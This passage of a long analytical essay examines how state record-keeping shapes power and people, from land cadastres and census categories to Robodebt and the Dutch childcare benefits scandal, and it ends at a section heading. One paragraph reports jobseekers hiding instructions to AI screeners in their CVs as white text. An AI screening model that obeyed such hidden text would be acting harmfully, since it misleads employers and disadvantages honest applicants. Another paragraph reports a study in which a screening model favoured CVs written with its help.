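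Between 1960 and 2010, moving from no land register to a full one was associated with an immediate rise of about 1.9% in income per head. D'Arcy and colleagues extrapolate this to a long-run gain of 51%, compared with about 20% for a move to democracy. The long-run figure depends heavily on the share of a change in income that carries over to the next year. They estimate this share at about 96.4%, and 1.87 ÷ (1 − 0.964) gives roughly 51. The gain would be 37% if the share were 95%, and 94% if it were 98%. Most reforms are also much smaller than a move from no register to a full one, and a typical reform raises the score by about 0.3.

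Some evidence suggests that the registers did not cause all of this growth. In a separate analysis of countries that completed a full cadastre after 1900, income was already 8.4% higher than in comparable countries in the year of the reform. Buyers and banks could hardly have used a new register that much within a year. In Sweden, France, the Netherlands and Italy, growth had been falling before the reform, so some of the later improvement may have been a recovery that would have happened anyway. The effect was clear in Europe and Africa but close to zero in Asia and Latin America.

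*Cadasters, Asset Tangibility, and Growth* (Sever, 2026), a newer study of industries over the last six decades, also finds that cadastres promote growth. Sever expects them to matter most for firms with tangible assets. This evidence makes it more likely that the economic benefit is real, but a benefit to the economy doesn't necessarily give the state more power over it.

D'Arcy and colleagues found that better land registers had no effect on property taxes or on direct taxes in general, which a list of landowners should help most to collect. The registers did have a strong and immediate effect on indirect taxes. D'Arcy and colleagues suggest that secure ownership made households feel richer and brought businesses into the formal economy, so people spent more and paid more tax on what they bought. A typical reform also shortened the wait to register a property by about 29 days, when the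 average wait was 64. On this reading, land registers helped governments mainly by making it easier for citizens to deal with one another, which produced extra business that the treasury could tax without knowing more about anyone.

### Why comparisons within and between countries disagree

Comparisons between countries tend to overstate the effect of records because governments rarely introduce a register by itself, and a regression can easily attribute the combined effects of several reforms to the register. Sweden began its maps in 1628, during a period of military, legal, educational and tax reform. Napoleon's ministers started the French cadastre in the same era as a new legal code, standard measures and a reorganized administration. Degrave's comparison of cantons avoids this problem because the legal code applied in all of them, surveyed or not.

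But comparisons within a country can understate the effect. If the finance ministry learned something from the first surveys and applied it everywhere, every department would have changed together, and Degrave's method would have found no difference between them. A national register may also be more useful when it is complete. A bank in Paris that wants to lend against land all over France gains little from maps of a third of it. I expect the true effect of the cadastre to be larger than Degrave's main estimates but much smaller than the cross-country figures suggest.

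Cross-country datasets often record a reform as a single date, but a cadastre can take thirty years or more to build. By the time surveyors finished the French one, few people in power wanted to use it as Napoleon had intended. Dating the reform to 1807 would therefore attribute powers to the state that it did not yet have, some of which it never acquired.

One within-country study has a strongly positive result. *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024), by Francisco Garfias and Emily Sellars, examines colonial Mexico, where the Spanish crown often had to let local elites govern on its behalf because it couldn't observe what they were doing. Once the crown could monitor them, it had reason to replace them with its own agents. It then had more reason to pay for censuses and tax offices, which would have been of little use while local elites kept the revenue. A small improvement in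 information could therefore lead to a lasting difference between regions.

The selection explanation needs a loop much like this one, so it matters why the loop operated in Mexico and not in France. The improvement in Mexico came from a change in silver refining, according to PoliSciData's *How Silver Refining Centralized Power in Colonial Mexico*. Degrave points out that such a study does not measure the effect of a government's own investment in records. The crown learned more without first having to persuade local elites to accept a survey. Napoleon's surveyors needed a decades-long agreement among the powerful, which they didn't get.

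### Who has to cooperate

Landowners who can't prevent a register can still distort what it records. If an owner's friends on the local commission value a 100,000-peso estate at 20,000, a 1% tax comes to 200 pesos instead of 1,000. The same entry records the estate's boundaries, so the owner can use it in court to remove peasants who farm the edges. Such a register helps courts identify the land more than it helps the tax office assess it.

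Degrave cites two studies of this behaviour in the twentieth century, by Mariano Sánchez-Talanquer on Colombia and by Darin Christensen and Francisco Garfias on Brazil. In both countries, elites used land registration to keep their taxes low and enforce their property claims. The title of Sánchez-Talanquer's article, *One-Eyed State*, aptly describes a government that knows who owns the land but not what it is worth. He regards Colombia's cadastre as a real gain in legibility only after 1935, when it became centralized. Local elites had influenced the earlier registers.

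Elites sometimes willingly help states collect information. Chilean landowners had feared that official statistics would lead to higher taxes, but by the late 1860s they were coming to believe that better information would make crop prices more predictable. Their national association then pressed officials to collect more detailed figures. In Argentina, the main lobby of large farmers lent its expertise to the census. Manufacturers were warier because they wanted protection, while the leading statisticians favoured free trade. When the statistics office asked two industrial associations for help in 1885, only one agreed. Industries that gained protective tariffs, such as wine, beer and flour, later cooperated more than others. Even so, the 1895 census counted factories accurately, since owners could hardly hide them, but had poor figures for their output and capital, which owners could more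 easily conceal.

The extra power depended on this cooperation. The landowners who supplied Chile's crop statistics were helping the government to do things they approved of, and could have stopped helping. Competition between states would therefore have favoured those that combined good records with elites who tolerated their use. Two countries could have identical registers, but the one whose landowners had undervalued their estates would have less money for its army. A rival could also copy a register much more easily than the political bargain behind it.

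The pressure is stronger when someone other than the taxpayer supplies the information. A landowner who values his own estate for tax loses money by being honest. Antoine's present-day employer reports his wages every month but does not owe the tax on them, so it usually has little to gain by lying. The tax office now needs the employer's cooperation instead of Antoine's.

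## How did social statistics change the people they described?

People are harder to record than land, because they can find out how officials have classified them and behave differently as a result. In the nineteenth century, governments began to publish figures on crime, suicide, poverty and occupation, and some of the categories they invented became part of how people saw themselves. Record-keeping could therefore change a society, perhaps without anyone planning it, even where it raised little revenue, as with the French cadastre.

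### Counting sickness, crime and work

In *Biopower and the Avalanche of Printed Numbers*, the philosopher Ian Hacking dates the change to 1820–1840. One of his examples is sickness. British workmen formed friendly societies, clubs that paid members who fell ill, but nobody knew how much to charge. In 1825 a parliamentary committee consulted John Finlaison, the chief actuary of the National Debt Office, who replied that death followed a known law but sickness did not. The committee then showed him Scottish figures for the average amount of sickness at each age. Finlaison compared them with figures for the army in England, which he expected to be the healthiest group in the country, and found more than three times as much sickness in the army. He concluded that the Scottish figures must be wrong, but in fact the army's barracks were deadly.

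By 1837 the statistician William Farr could publish laws of sickness for different regions and occupations. He took some of his data from old employment ledgers that nobody had thought to use. People could now think of sickness as a rate across a population, one that a government might be expected to reduce.

The French Ministry of Justice published annual crime figures from 1826, and the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet was struck by how little they changed from year to year. *Statistics and Social Critique* (Desrosières, 2014) explains that this regularity encouraged people to study society separately from the individuals in it. Conservatives could conclude that nothing would ever change, and socialists that reforming individual employers was pointless and the whole system had to go. The figures also frightened their readers. Hacking thinks a Parisian in 1832 worried about crime much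 more than a New Yorker did in the early 1980s.

Anyone who counts people has to decide how to classify them. The French census of 1872 had a category for acrobats, charlatans and animal showmen, which listed 1,652 men, 785 women and their 255 servants. Hacking argues that officials designing tables like these created the class structure through which people later viewed their society. That is probably too strong, since mill workers could notice their common interests without official tables, though the tables did let them say how many of them there were.

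Governments hoped that the figures would help them improve and calm the poor. Hacking notes that the enthusiasm for statistics ran from the revolutions of 1830 to those of 1848, which it failed to prevent. He claims that this kind of deliberate control never worked, but some of his own evidence suggests otherwise. In the 1820s the British government was losing money on the annuities it sold because its life expectancy tables were unsuitable, and Farr's tables from the 1851 census solved the problem. Hacking is more convincing about the new categories, which changed how people saw themselves in ways officials had not intended.

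### Why weak officials wanted numbers

Some officials adopted statistics for reasons other than controlling the poor. The historian Theodore Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, argues that officials and professions often turn to numbers because they are weak and distrusted. An aristocrat who governs by right can rely on his own judgement, but an official with powerful critics needs to show that he followed a rule, or they will accuse him of favouritism.

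Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits would exceed its costs. Congressmen who wanted projects for their districts rarely examined the calculations. But electricity companies objected to public dams and railways objected to canals, so both sent people to hearings to question the Corps about its traffic forecasts and interest rates.

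The Corps also fought a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, over a dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice of agency was to depend on whether the dam would do more for irrigation or for flood control. The agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. The open fight lasted more than a decade. To avoid another, the government moved towards uniform methods, and the agencies increasingly hired economists to apply them. Both agencies lost some of their independence.

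The engineers spelled out their methods because opponents kept asking about them, not because they wished to control the population. They did care about power, since they wanted to build dams. Porter describes the authority that experts gain in this way as "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". People accept the result because the expert seems to have had no say in it.

Numbers adopted to answer distrust can still shift power. Standardized tests reassured parents who suspected unfairness, but also helped school administrators assert authority over teachers. This fits the emergent account well, since distrust could push many agencies towards data without any of them wanting more control. If Porter is right, agencies should adopt explicit, data-based rules fastest where courts, rivals and journalists can challenge them. If rulers instead adopt records mainly to entrench themselves,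 the fastest adopters should include governments that nobody can challenge. Porter's cases are mostly American, though, and he thinks European elites had enough standing to manage without such rules for longer.

Desrosières extends the idea of numbers as a "tool of weakness" to people outside government. Thomas Piketty and other economists measured the incomes of the richest 1% separately, where earlier researchers had usually looked at the richest 10%, and Occupy Wall Street protesters turned the result into the slogan "We are the 99%". Other attempts failed, including a 2007 proposal by a group of French researchers and activists for a figure that would include inadequate jobs as well as unemployment. They had in mind workers like Antoine, who might get one hour's paid pruning in a February week, because statisticians and unions dispute whether such a person is unemployed. No institution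 adopted the new figure, and the official one remained in use.

People may also stop believing that statistics can help them. *Retroaction* (Desrosières, 2015) describes a young researcher at the French statistics office who asked trade-union demonstrators to sign a petition defending public statistics. One told her, "Your statistics are only used to control us."

### The looping effect

In *Kinds of People* (2006), Hacking calls people "moving targets", because studying them can change them. He names the process the looping effect, and his simplest example is the diagnosis of multiple personality:

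1. *Experts create a category.* Around 1970 a few American psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality, after some sensational cases.
2. *Institutions sort people into it.* Clinics, weekend courses for therapists and television talk shows spread the diagnosis.
3. *People respond.* Early patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. Therapists believed that childhood sexual abuse caused the disorder, and patients duly recovered memories of abuse. In 1986 Hacking wrote that there could never be a bar for people with multiple personalities, and in 1991 he went to one.
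4. *The category changes.* A large number of personalities became a standard symptom, which affected the next patients. Psychiatrists later renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder and stopped expecting a cast of separate characters, and patients stopped having them.

Hacking claims that in 1955 people did not experience themselves or live with others in this way, but in 1985 some did. He is not accusing the patients of pretending, and both believers in the diagnosis and sceptics can accept his claim.

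The effect is weaker or slower for other categories. In *Making Up People*, an essay in the London Review of Books, Hacking says it would be absurd to claim that autism did not exist before a psychiatrist named it in 1943. The possibility of living as a "high-functioning" autistic adult, with a name for it and other people who shared it, came later. An early British count found 4.5 autistic children per 10,000, while an American survey in 2006 found 57. No one could tell from the counts alone how much of the rise came from more autism and how much from wider definitions and more alert doctors.

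Loops are generally hard to study because a category can grow when people change, when the definition changes, or both. Hacking also concedes that someone could attribute the changes in people to treatment rather than to ideas about them. The two are hard to separate in practice. For example, if a school offers extra help only to children with a diagnosis, parents have a reason to seek one, and the diagnosis matters because of the help attached to it.

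### Caste in the Indian census

Unlike most psychiatric patients, people counted in a census don't seek out their classification. The British had been recording caste in India for decades when Herbert Risley, who ran the 1901 census, decided to arrange castes by social rank. He needed the ranking to organize his tables, but he also unintentionally gave caste activists an official list on which to seek a higher place.

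Groups that disliked their rank formed associations and petitioned the census authorities for a higher one or a more prestigious name. In Bengal, the petitions for the 1911 census weighed more than 50 kilograms. Officials turned most requests down, but the ranking caused so much trouble that they later dropped it. This case has all four steps of the loop, but differs in that these people knew exactly what the category was and asked the officials to change it.

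Historians disagree about how much the census itself changed caste in India. The anthropologist Nicholas Dirks, in *Castes of Mind* (2001), argues that caste was one identity among many until British rule made it the single system through which people understood Indian society. Others find more continuity. Norbert Peabody, for example, has shown that the kingdom of Marwar, in Rajasthan, was listing households by caste in the seventeenth century, long before the British governed there.

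Every caste in a province faced the same census, but castes with middling literacy were the most likely to petition. A caste with hardly any literate members would have struggled to organize, and one with many may already have been content with its rank. So slower changes, such as the spread of schooling, must have mattered as well as the census. But the petitions only show which castes used the opportunity the census created, not how important caste would have been if the British had never ranked it.

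### When the number becomes the target

The petitioners asked openly for a better entry, but people can also get one by other means, especially when money or jobs depend on it. Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in the 1970s, holds that the more officials use a number to make decisions, the more people will manipulate it and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor.

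The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt measured this in Chicago's elementary schools in *Rotten Apples* (2003). They looked for classes whose test scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and in which many pupils gave the same unusual run of answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year, and that small changes in incentives strongly affected how many cheated. The estimate leaves out honest teaching devoted entirely to test questions, which Campbell would also have counted as a distortion.

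Under Campbell's law, a measure can change without the people it describes changing, as when a teacher corrects a pupil's answer sheet. In Hacking's cases of the looping effect, people themselves come to live differently. Both can lead to a longer rulebook. Porter describes how tax accountants look for loopholes, the authorities write new regulations to close them, and the accountants then look for loopholes in the new regulations.

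### Classifications that people cannot see

Indian castes could petition over their rank because Risley had published his ranking. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, argue that machine learning is replacing visible feedback loops like this one with hidden ones. Without people's knowledge, a program assigns them to a category, records how they react and adjusts the category, so they still change the classification but no longer do it on purpose.

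Farrell and Fourcade's main example is credit in the United States. Until the 1970s, lenders routinely used race, gender or marital status to decide who could borrow, and refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, most of them poor and Black. Anyone who looked at a map could see the pattern, and the people it harmed had an obvious reason to act together. After the law banned such discrimination, lenders turned to individual scores. Later systems used even weaker signals, such as the average battery level of a person's phone. Borrowers grouped by battery level are unlikely to organise, because they do not know that they belong to a group.

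The old system was much worse for many borrowers, so visibility is not the only thing that matters. Farrell and Fourcade also draw mostly on examples from companies, which can keep their methods secret more easily than a public agency can. A legislature could require an agency to tell people which category they are in and why. This would help less when the category has no name that people would understand, as with the neural networks discussed earlier.

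### The legibility trap

Governments that adopt AI often give people a more formal way to respond, by holding meetings or inviting comments. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue that this often changes little because agencies record the comments that fit their categories, such as worries about data security, and leave out the ones that would limit them most, such as a demand not to use the system at all. Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap.

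Researchers examined 22 documents from three American cases. For each one, they noted whether it included residents' own words, how it described residents' contribution, and what it omitted that residents had said elsewhere.

| | System | What the documents show |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | Software that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment | The county reported six project meetings, but the families it scores do not appear as participants in any document |
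| Detroit | Police facial recognition | The council extended the contract in 2020 despite organized opposition. A 2021 ordinance required hearings and a vote on new surveillance tools, with an exception for emergencies that the police would define |
| Oakland, California | Police surveillance technology in general | The council must consider the advice of an independent commission before it approves a purchase |

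Oakland did best, according to Pandey and Saxena, because the power to refuse existed in law before any consultation began, the commission was independent of the police, the city had to justify each purchase, and reviews took place every year. Even so, a 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the City Attorney's office of withholding documents from the commission, which had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff.

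The evidence is strongest for Allegheny County, where the documents clearly show that the families were absent, and weaker for Detroit. The activist Tawana Petty told the Detroit council that the city was using facial recognition on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Pandey and Saxena argue that the record reduced her statement to a preference for the council to outweigh. But their source for the meeting is a local radio station's report, which quotes her directly, not the council's minutes. The councillors may have understood her and disagreed.

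The method has other limits. Documents cannot show what officials privately took from a meeting. The three places all had organized opposition, and Pandey and Saxena chose them for their differences rather than as a representative sample. They settled disagreements about coding by discussion and did not report how often they had agreed. They say a well-designed consultation would prove them wrong if it gave residents real control over a system in use without any outside legal authority behind it, but they had not found one.

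Pandey and Saxena say the trap does not depend on anyone's bad faith, which would make it a good example of emergent disempowerment. Their claim is plausible for a form with no box for "do not build this", but less plausible for Detroit's emergency exception, because somebody drafted that clause and critics pointed out the problem at the time.

### Adapting, evading and withdrawing

People who can't change how an institution classifies them can still adapt, evade or withdraw. They adapt by altering what they do or emphasize, evade by hiding or falsifying something, and withdraw by avoiding the institution altogether. Antoine could adapt by putting "seasonal harvest wages" at the top of his next letter to the benefits agency, evade the wage check by asking his employer to pay him in cash, or withdraw by no longer claiming benefits.

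The best recent evidence of adaptation concerns jobs and admissions rather than benefits. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran a dozen studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who thought AI would assess them presented themselves as more analytical, and played down their intuition and emotions, compared with people who expected a human assessor. They acted on a belief about what AI assessment rewards, and the experiments did not require that belief to be true. A hidden classification can therefore change how people behave, though perhaps not in a way anyone wanted.

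Applicants also have reason to write their CVs with AI. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, simulated recruitment for 24 occupations. Candidates who used the screening language model to write their CVs were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. An employer could easily be favouring these CVs without knowing it.

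Employers can change their behavior in turn. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Before language models became available, employers would pay more for workers who tailored their applications to the job, since the effort was a sign of ability. Afterwards they would not. Each applicant had a good reason to use the new tool, but together they made honest effort harder to recognize. In a model of a market where written applications reveal nothing about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

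Evasion is different because the applicant is trying to deceive the reader. The *New York Times* reported in October 2025 that some jobseekers were hiding instructions to AI in their CVs, for example in white text on white. The staffing company ManpowerGroup told the newspaper that it found hidden text in about 10% of the CVs it scanned with AI. Agencies can search for tricks like this, but the searches may also flag people who just used an odd template.

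Withdrawal is the hardest response to observe, because people who withdraw leave fewer records. The sociologist Sarah Brayne measured it using American surveys in *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (2014). People whom the police had stopped, arrested or jailed were less likely than similar people to deal with hospitals, banks, schools and formal employers, all of which keep records. They were no less likely to take part in religious or volunteer groups, which mostly don't keep records. This suggests that they were avoiding records rather than other people, though a survey can't completely rule out other differences between them and the comparison group.

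An agency could easily mistake people giving up on benefits for success. If Antoine stops claiming because he fears another wrong deduction, the agency's spending falls by as much as if he had found a better job.

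## What happens to public services when decisions run on data?

A clerk who knew Antoine might wonder why he had stopped claiming and phone him, but a program that compares wages with claims would miss the change because it has no claim to check. The clerk's freedom to phone him is a small example of discretion, the room that rules leave for an official's own judgement. When software takes over routine decisions, people still exercise that judgement, but they usually never meet a claimant.

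### From the counter to the design office

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that police officers, welfare workers and other officials who deal directly with the public make policy as well as carry it out. These officials have real leeway over benefits or penalties. Because rules never foresee every case and time is always short, they develop routines, which become the policy that people experience.

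*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how two Dutch services moved this power elsewhere. The officials who awarded student grants used to know most of their applicants and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They could also be arbitrary. They decided a girl needed less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and the head of the department turned down applicants he had seen arriving by car.

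The student grants office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print letters. But standard letters required standard types of decision, which required standard questions. By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposed decision. A 1986 law set out the assessment in such detail that staff only typed in the forms, and a person looked at a case only if the student objected. Later, students entered their own data, and the system retrieved income data from the tax authorities.

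Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, a camera photographed the number plate, a computer sent the fine, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

The designers of these systems also had discretion, because they had to turn vague legal terms into exact instructions. In the grants system, they chose a reading of the travel expense rules that a court later rejected. A designer's misreading affects every caseworker's cases instead of just one's, but it is also easier to correct everywhere at once.

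Many applicants gained from the change. The computer had no data on who could sew. A study that Bovens and Zouridis cite found that legal quality improved strongly when software fully supported a decision. Most errors occurred when the software gave only partial support, because officials relied on it too heavily.

Ministers and politicians approved each new law and investment, but according to Bovens and Zouridis, no one explicitly debated whether the overall change was desirable. New software also encouraged agencies to centralise and standardise, which made more software possible. This is good evidence for the emergent account, at least for how discretion moved. Bovens and Zouridis recommended hardship clauses, which let officials depart from a rule when it would produce an unjust result. Two years later, the Dutch government had a chance to adopt one.

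### Robodebt

For years, Australia's Department of Human Services had compared the incomes that benefit recipients declared with those their employers reported to the tax office. Each year it picked the roughly 20,000 files that looked most likely to contain an overpayment. An officer then read each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015, removed most of that work. The royal commission describes the method in its overview, which the law blog barnoldlaw reproduced at length in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The department planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years. It told recipients to go online and explain any difference between the two incomes. If they didn't reply, or only confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the fortnights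 in the period, which was often the whole year. It then demanded repayment for any fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit paid.

A hypothetical fruit picker earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights without claiming anything, then claims a benefit for the 13 fortnights when there is no work. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. The picker has followed the rules and owes nothing. But the system averages the year's A$13,000 to A$500 for each of 26 fortnights, so it calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, or A$2,600 in total. The scheme also charged a 10% penalty, which brings the demand to A$2,860.

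Australian law based the benefit on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that help would arrive when it was needed. An expert who studied income averaging for the royal commission wrote in The Conversation that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The government expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Saving that much was possible only if few staff were involved. The department left the compliance team's phone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online. It asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. In the pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had gone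 through the online system.

Officials and ministers had plenty of warning:

- In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law.
- In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document stating that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and said that no new law was necessary. The royal commission found the proposal misleading, as the Law Society Journal reports.
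- From December 2016 the press carried stories of false debts and of a young man's suicide. The main association of welfare charities explained the problem with averaging to the minister. The government responded by attacking its critics.
- The Commonwealth Ombudsman asked about legality in 2017, but accepted the departments' explanations and reported that the debts were accurate. Ministers then cited the report against other critics.
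- Tribunal members cancelled debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those people's cases and went on averaging everyone else's. It helped that the tribunal did not publish these decisions.
- In August 2018 outside solicitors sent draft advice that averaging was unlawful. Nobody had it finalised.

Two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019, and in November the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. Bill Shorten, the minister responsible when the commission reported, put the number of victims at 433,000, according to The New Daily (2023).

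Robodebt also failed to save money. Its planned savings eventually grew to A$4.7 billion, but AAP reports that it saved only A$406 million and cost A$971 million. Ministers funded it on the basis of a forecast, which complicates the idea that finance ministries reward agencies for countable savings. The forecast assumed that old files would yield savings in proportion to their number, although officers had already reviewed the roughly 20,000 most promising files for each year.

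The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It said people should have a clear way to challenge automated decisions, and agencies should publish the rules in their software so that independent experts could examine them. It also said departments should document the assumptions behind any savings they promised, consult frontline staff about new programmes, and have their senior managers spend some time serving the public.

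Haste and bad software caused some of the harm. The system sometimes counted the same earnings twice because an employer's name appeared in two forms, and nobody had tested the screens on users. But the central calculation was a division that a clerk could have done on paper. People chose to treat the result as proof of a debt, and other people chose to keep the legal problem out of a cabinet paper. These choices were intentional, though motivated by a budget target. Nothing in the commission's overview suggests that anyone wanted to entrench themselves in power, so "deliberate capture" is a poor description. The aim was to save money, partly by making the department hard to reach.

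### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2005 the Netherlands paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked later whether they were entitled to it. The tax authority ran the scheme, and the Ministry of Social Affairs set its rules. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, traces much of what followed to the cabinet's decision in 2004 to reject a hardship clause. The Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the country's highest general administrative court, had recommended the clause. The cabinet's reason was essentially that the benefits department was supposed to work like a machine and exceptions would get in the way.

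Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare. In 2009 the tax authority asked the government's lawyer whether it could reclaim the whole allowance from parents who had not paid their part. The lawyer favoured a reduced allowance and an individual assessment of each case, but called the stricter reading "arguable". The tax authority chose the stricter reading and soon applied it to paperwork errors as well, so a missing signature could cost a family a year's allowance.

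In a hypothetical case, a family's childcare costs €10,000 a year, of which the allowance covers 90%. The parents owe the remaining €1,000 but pay only €900. If the allowance covered 90% of the €9,900 the provider received, it would come to €8,910, and the parents would have to return €90. Under the rule that officials called "all or nothing", they would have to return the full €9,000. Poorer families got larger allowances, so they faced the largest repayment demands.

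In 2013 the press exposed a Bulgarian gang that had claimed Dutch benefits using false addresses, and politicians demanded tougher action. The tax authority set up a team to investigate organisers of fraud, such as dishonest childcare agencies. When it suspected an agency, it often stopped the allowances of all the agency's clients. In one case, officials ordered that allowances be stopped for about 302 parents more than a month before they inspected the agency's records. Investigators and prosecutors then concluded there was no evidence of fraud at the agency.

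The tax authority also used a model, trained on past correct and incorrect applications, to select suspicious applications for manual checks. One of the model's several dozen indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using this indicator was discriminatory.

The benefits department's funding reinforced this. It received €25 million a year for extra checks, enough for about 100 staff, on condition that it recovered the same amount by reducing incorrect payments. This is an example of the budget mechanism described earlier, in which an agency grows because it can count what it saves. In late 2018 the department moved staff from handling parents' objections to making checks so it could meet the target. A new director then had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks.

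People who owed money could ask for an affordable repayment plan, unless officials decided they had acted with malice or gross negligence. Between 2012 and 2019, officials applied that label to 25,000–35,000 people, who had to repay everything within two years or risk losing their car or home. A later random check found that 94% of the labels were unjustified by 2020 standards. In a 2016 memo, officials proposed applying the label automatically to any parent who owed more than €3,000, to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests. It is unclear whether anyone acted on the proposal.

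The warnings had limited effect even when a minister agreed with them. In late 2012 Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, wanted to recover only the unpaid contributions from one group of parents, but he gave way after the Council of State upheld full repayment and his officials told him he had no legal alternative. Two years later tax officials proposed a milder rule, but officials at Social Affairs opposed it and neither ministry's politicians pursued the matter. In 2017 the benefits department's management declined an internal recommendation to compensate the roughly 302 parents, and the National Ombudsman criticised how the parents had been treated. The Council of State reversed its position only in October 2019, and the government ended the full-repayment rule that December.

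The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) puts the number of children removed at 3,104. Neither figure shows how many of these children would have stayed at home without the scandal.

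A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law", 2024), blamed parliament, the government and the courts. It recommended a right to personal contact with officials and the eventual abolition of the benefits system. It also warned that the underlying causes remained. Compensation has created a new problem of sorting victims from non-victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports newspaper findings that at least 20,000 recipients were not really victims.

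The Dutch case fits the emergent account better than Robodebt does. The cabinet rejected the hardship clause so that the benefits department could work like a machine. Five years later, the tax authority chose the strict reading because it thought it was dealing with fraud, though the document the first inquiry cites for this choice doesn't make clear exactly who made it. The court, the savings target and the split between two ministries then made both decisions harder to undo. The learning model mattered less than its reputation suggests. It helped determine whom officials checked, but the repayment rule, which needed no software, determined how much a mistake cost.

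### Why most flags can be wrong

A senior Dutch tax official assumed that about 80% of a suspect agency's clients were "bad" and 20% "good". The inquiry found no data behind the figures. When a program that looks very accurate searches a whole population, it can easily flag four "good" people for every "bad" one.

Suppose a country has 50 million people, of whom 0.5% commit fraud. Its fraud-detection program catches 95% of fraudsters and wrongly flags 2% of honest people.

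| | Number of people | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 250,000 | 237,500 |
| Honest | 49,750,000 | 995,000 |
| Total | 50,000,000 | 1,232,500 |

Only 19% of the flags are correct, because there are 199 honest people for every fraudster and even a small error rate among them produces many mistakes. If 5% of people committed fraud, 71% of the same program's flags would be correct. The clients of a suspect agency might well include more fraudsters than the general population, so we can't infer the true Dutch figure from this example. It does show why a public agency needs to measure that figure before it acts.

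A second check can help a great deal. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, both checks would flag 225,625 fraudsters and 19,900 honest people, so 92% of the remaining flags would be correct. The check isn't independent if an official just rereads the same faulty record, but it may be if the official phones the employer.

At two hours each, such checks on the first set of flags would take about 1,500 officials a full year. An agency with a savings target therefore has a reason to skip them and leave the flagged person to prove the program wrong, as happened under Robodebt.

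### When being recorded helps

The historians Simon Szreter and Keith Breckenridge, who edited *Registration and Recognition* (2012), argue that scholars have paid too much attention to registration as surveillance and too little to what people gain from it. English parishes had to record baptisms, marriages and burials from 1538. Szreter has argued that these registers helped ordinary people prove their right to an inheritance, or show that they belonged to a parish and could claim poor relief there. A person with no record may avoid paying tax, but may also be unable to claim a pension.

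The best experimental evidence comes from India. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar worked with the state of Andhra Pradesh as it introduced smartcards that used fingerprints to confirm the identity of pensioners and workers on a public employment scheme. The researchers randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts, with about 19 million people, got the cards.

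*Building State Capacity* (2016) reports that workers in the areas with cards got their wages sooner and spent about a fifth less time collecting each payment. The share of the employment scheme's money that was lost before reaching workers fell by about 40%. More than 90% of surveyed users preferred the new system. These gains came even though only about half of payments had switched to the cards after two years. Workers also gained because local officials who had been pocketing wages lost power over them, much as Antoine gained when his employer no longer kept the poor list.

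The same economists got much less encouraging results in the state of Jharkhand, where the government required people to confirm their identity through Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system, before collecting subsidised food. The requirement alone did not measurably reduce theft. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about 10% of the value of their food. The state then began using the transaction records to decide how much grain to send to each shop. Theft fell, but people also received less food. Between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost their benefits at some point during the reform.

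The two trials covered different programmes in different states, so biometrics can't explain the contrast. A more likely reason is that Andhra Pradesh kept paying people who had no card, whereas Jharkhand made it much harder for people without a linked number to get their food. Jharkhand was also trying to save money, while Andhra Pradesh was mainly trying to improve payments. The lesson, similar to that of the Dutch hardship clause, is that people benefit more safely from records when an official can still help someone whose record is missing or wrong.

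### Officials who correct the system

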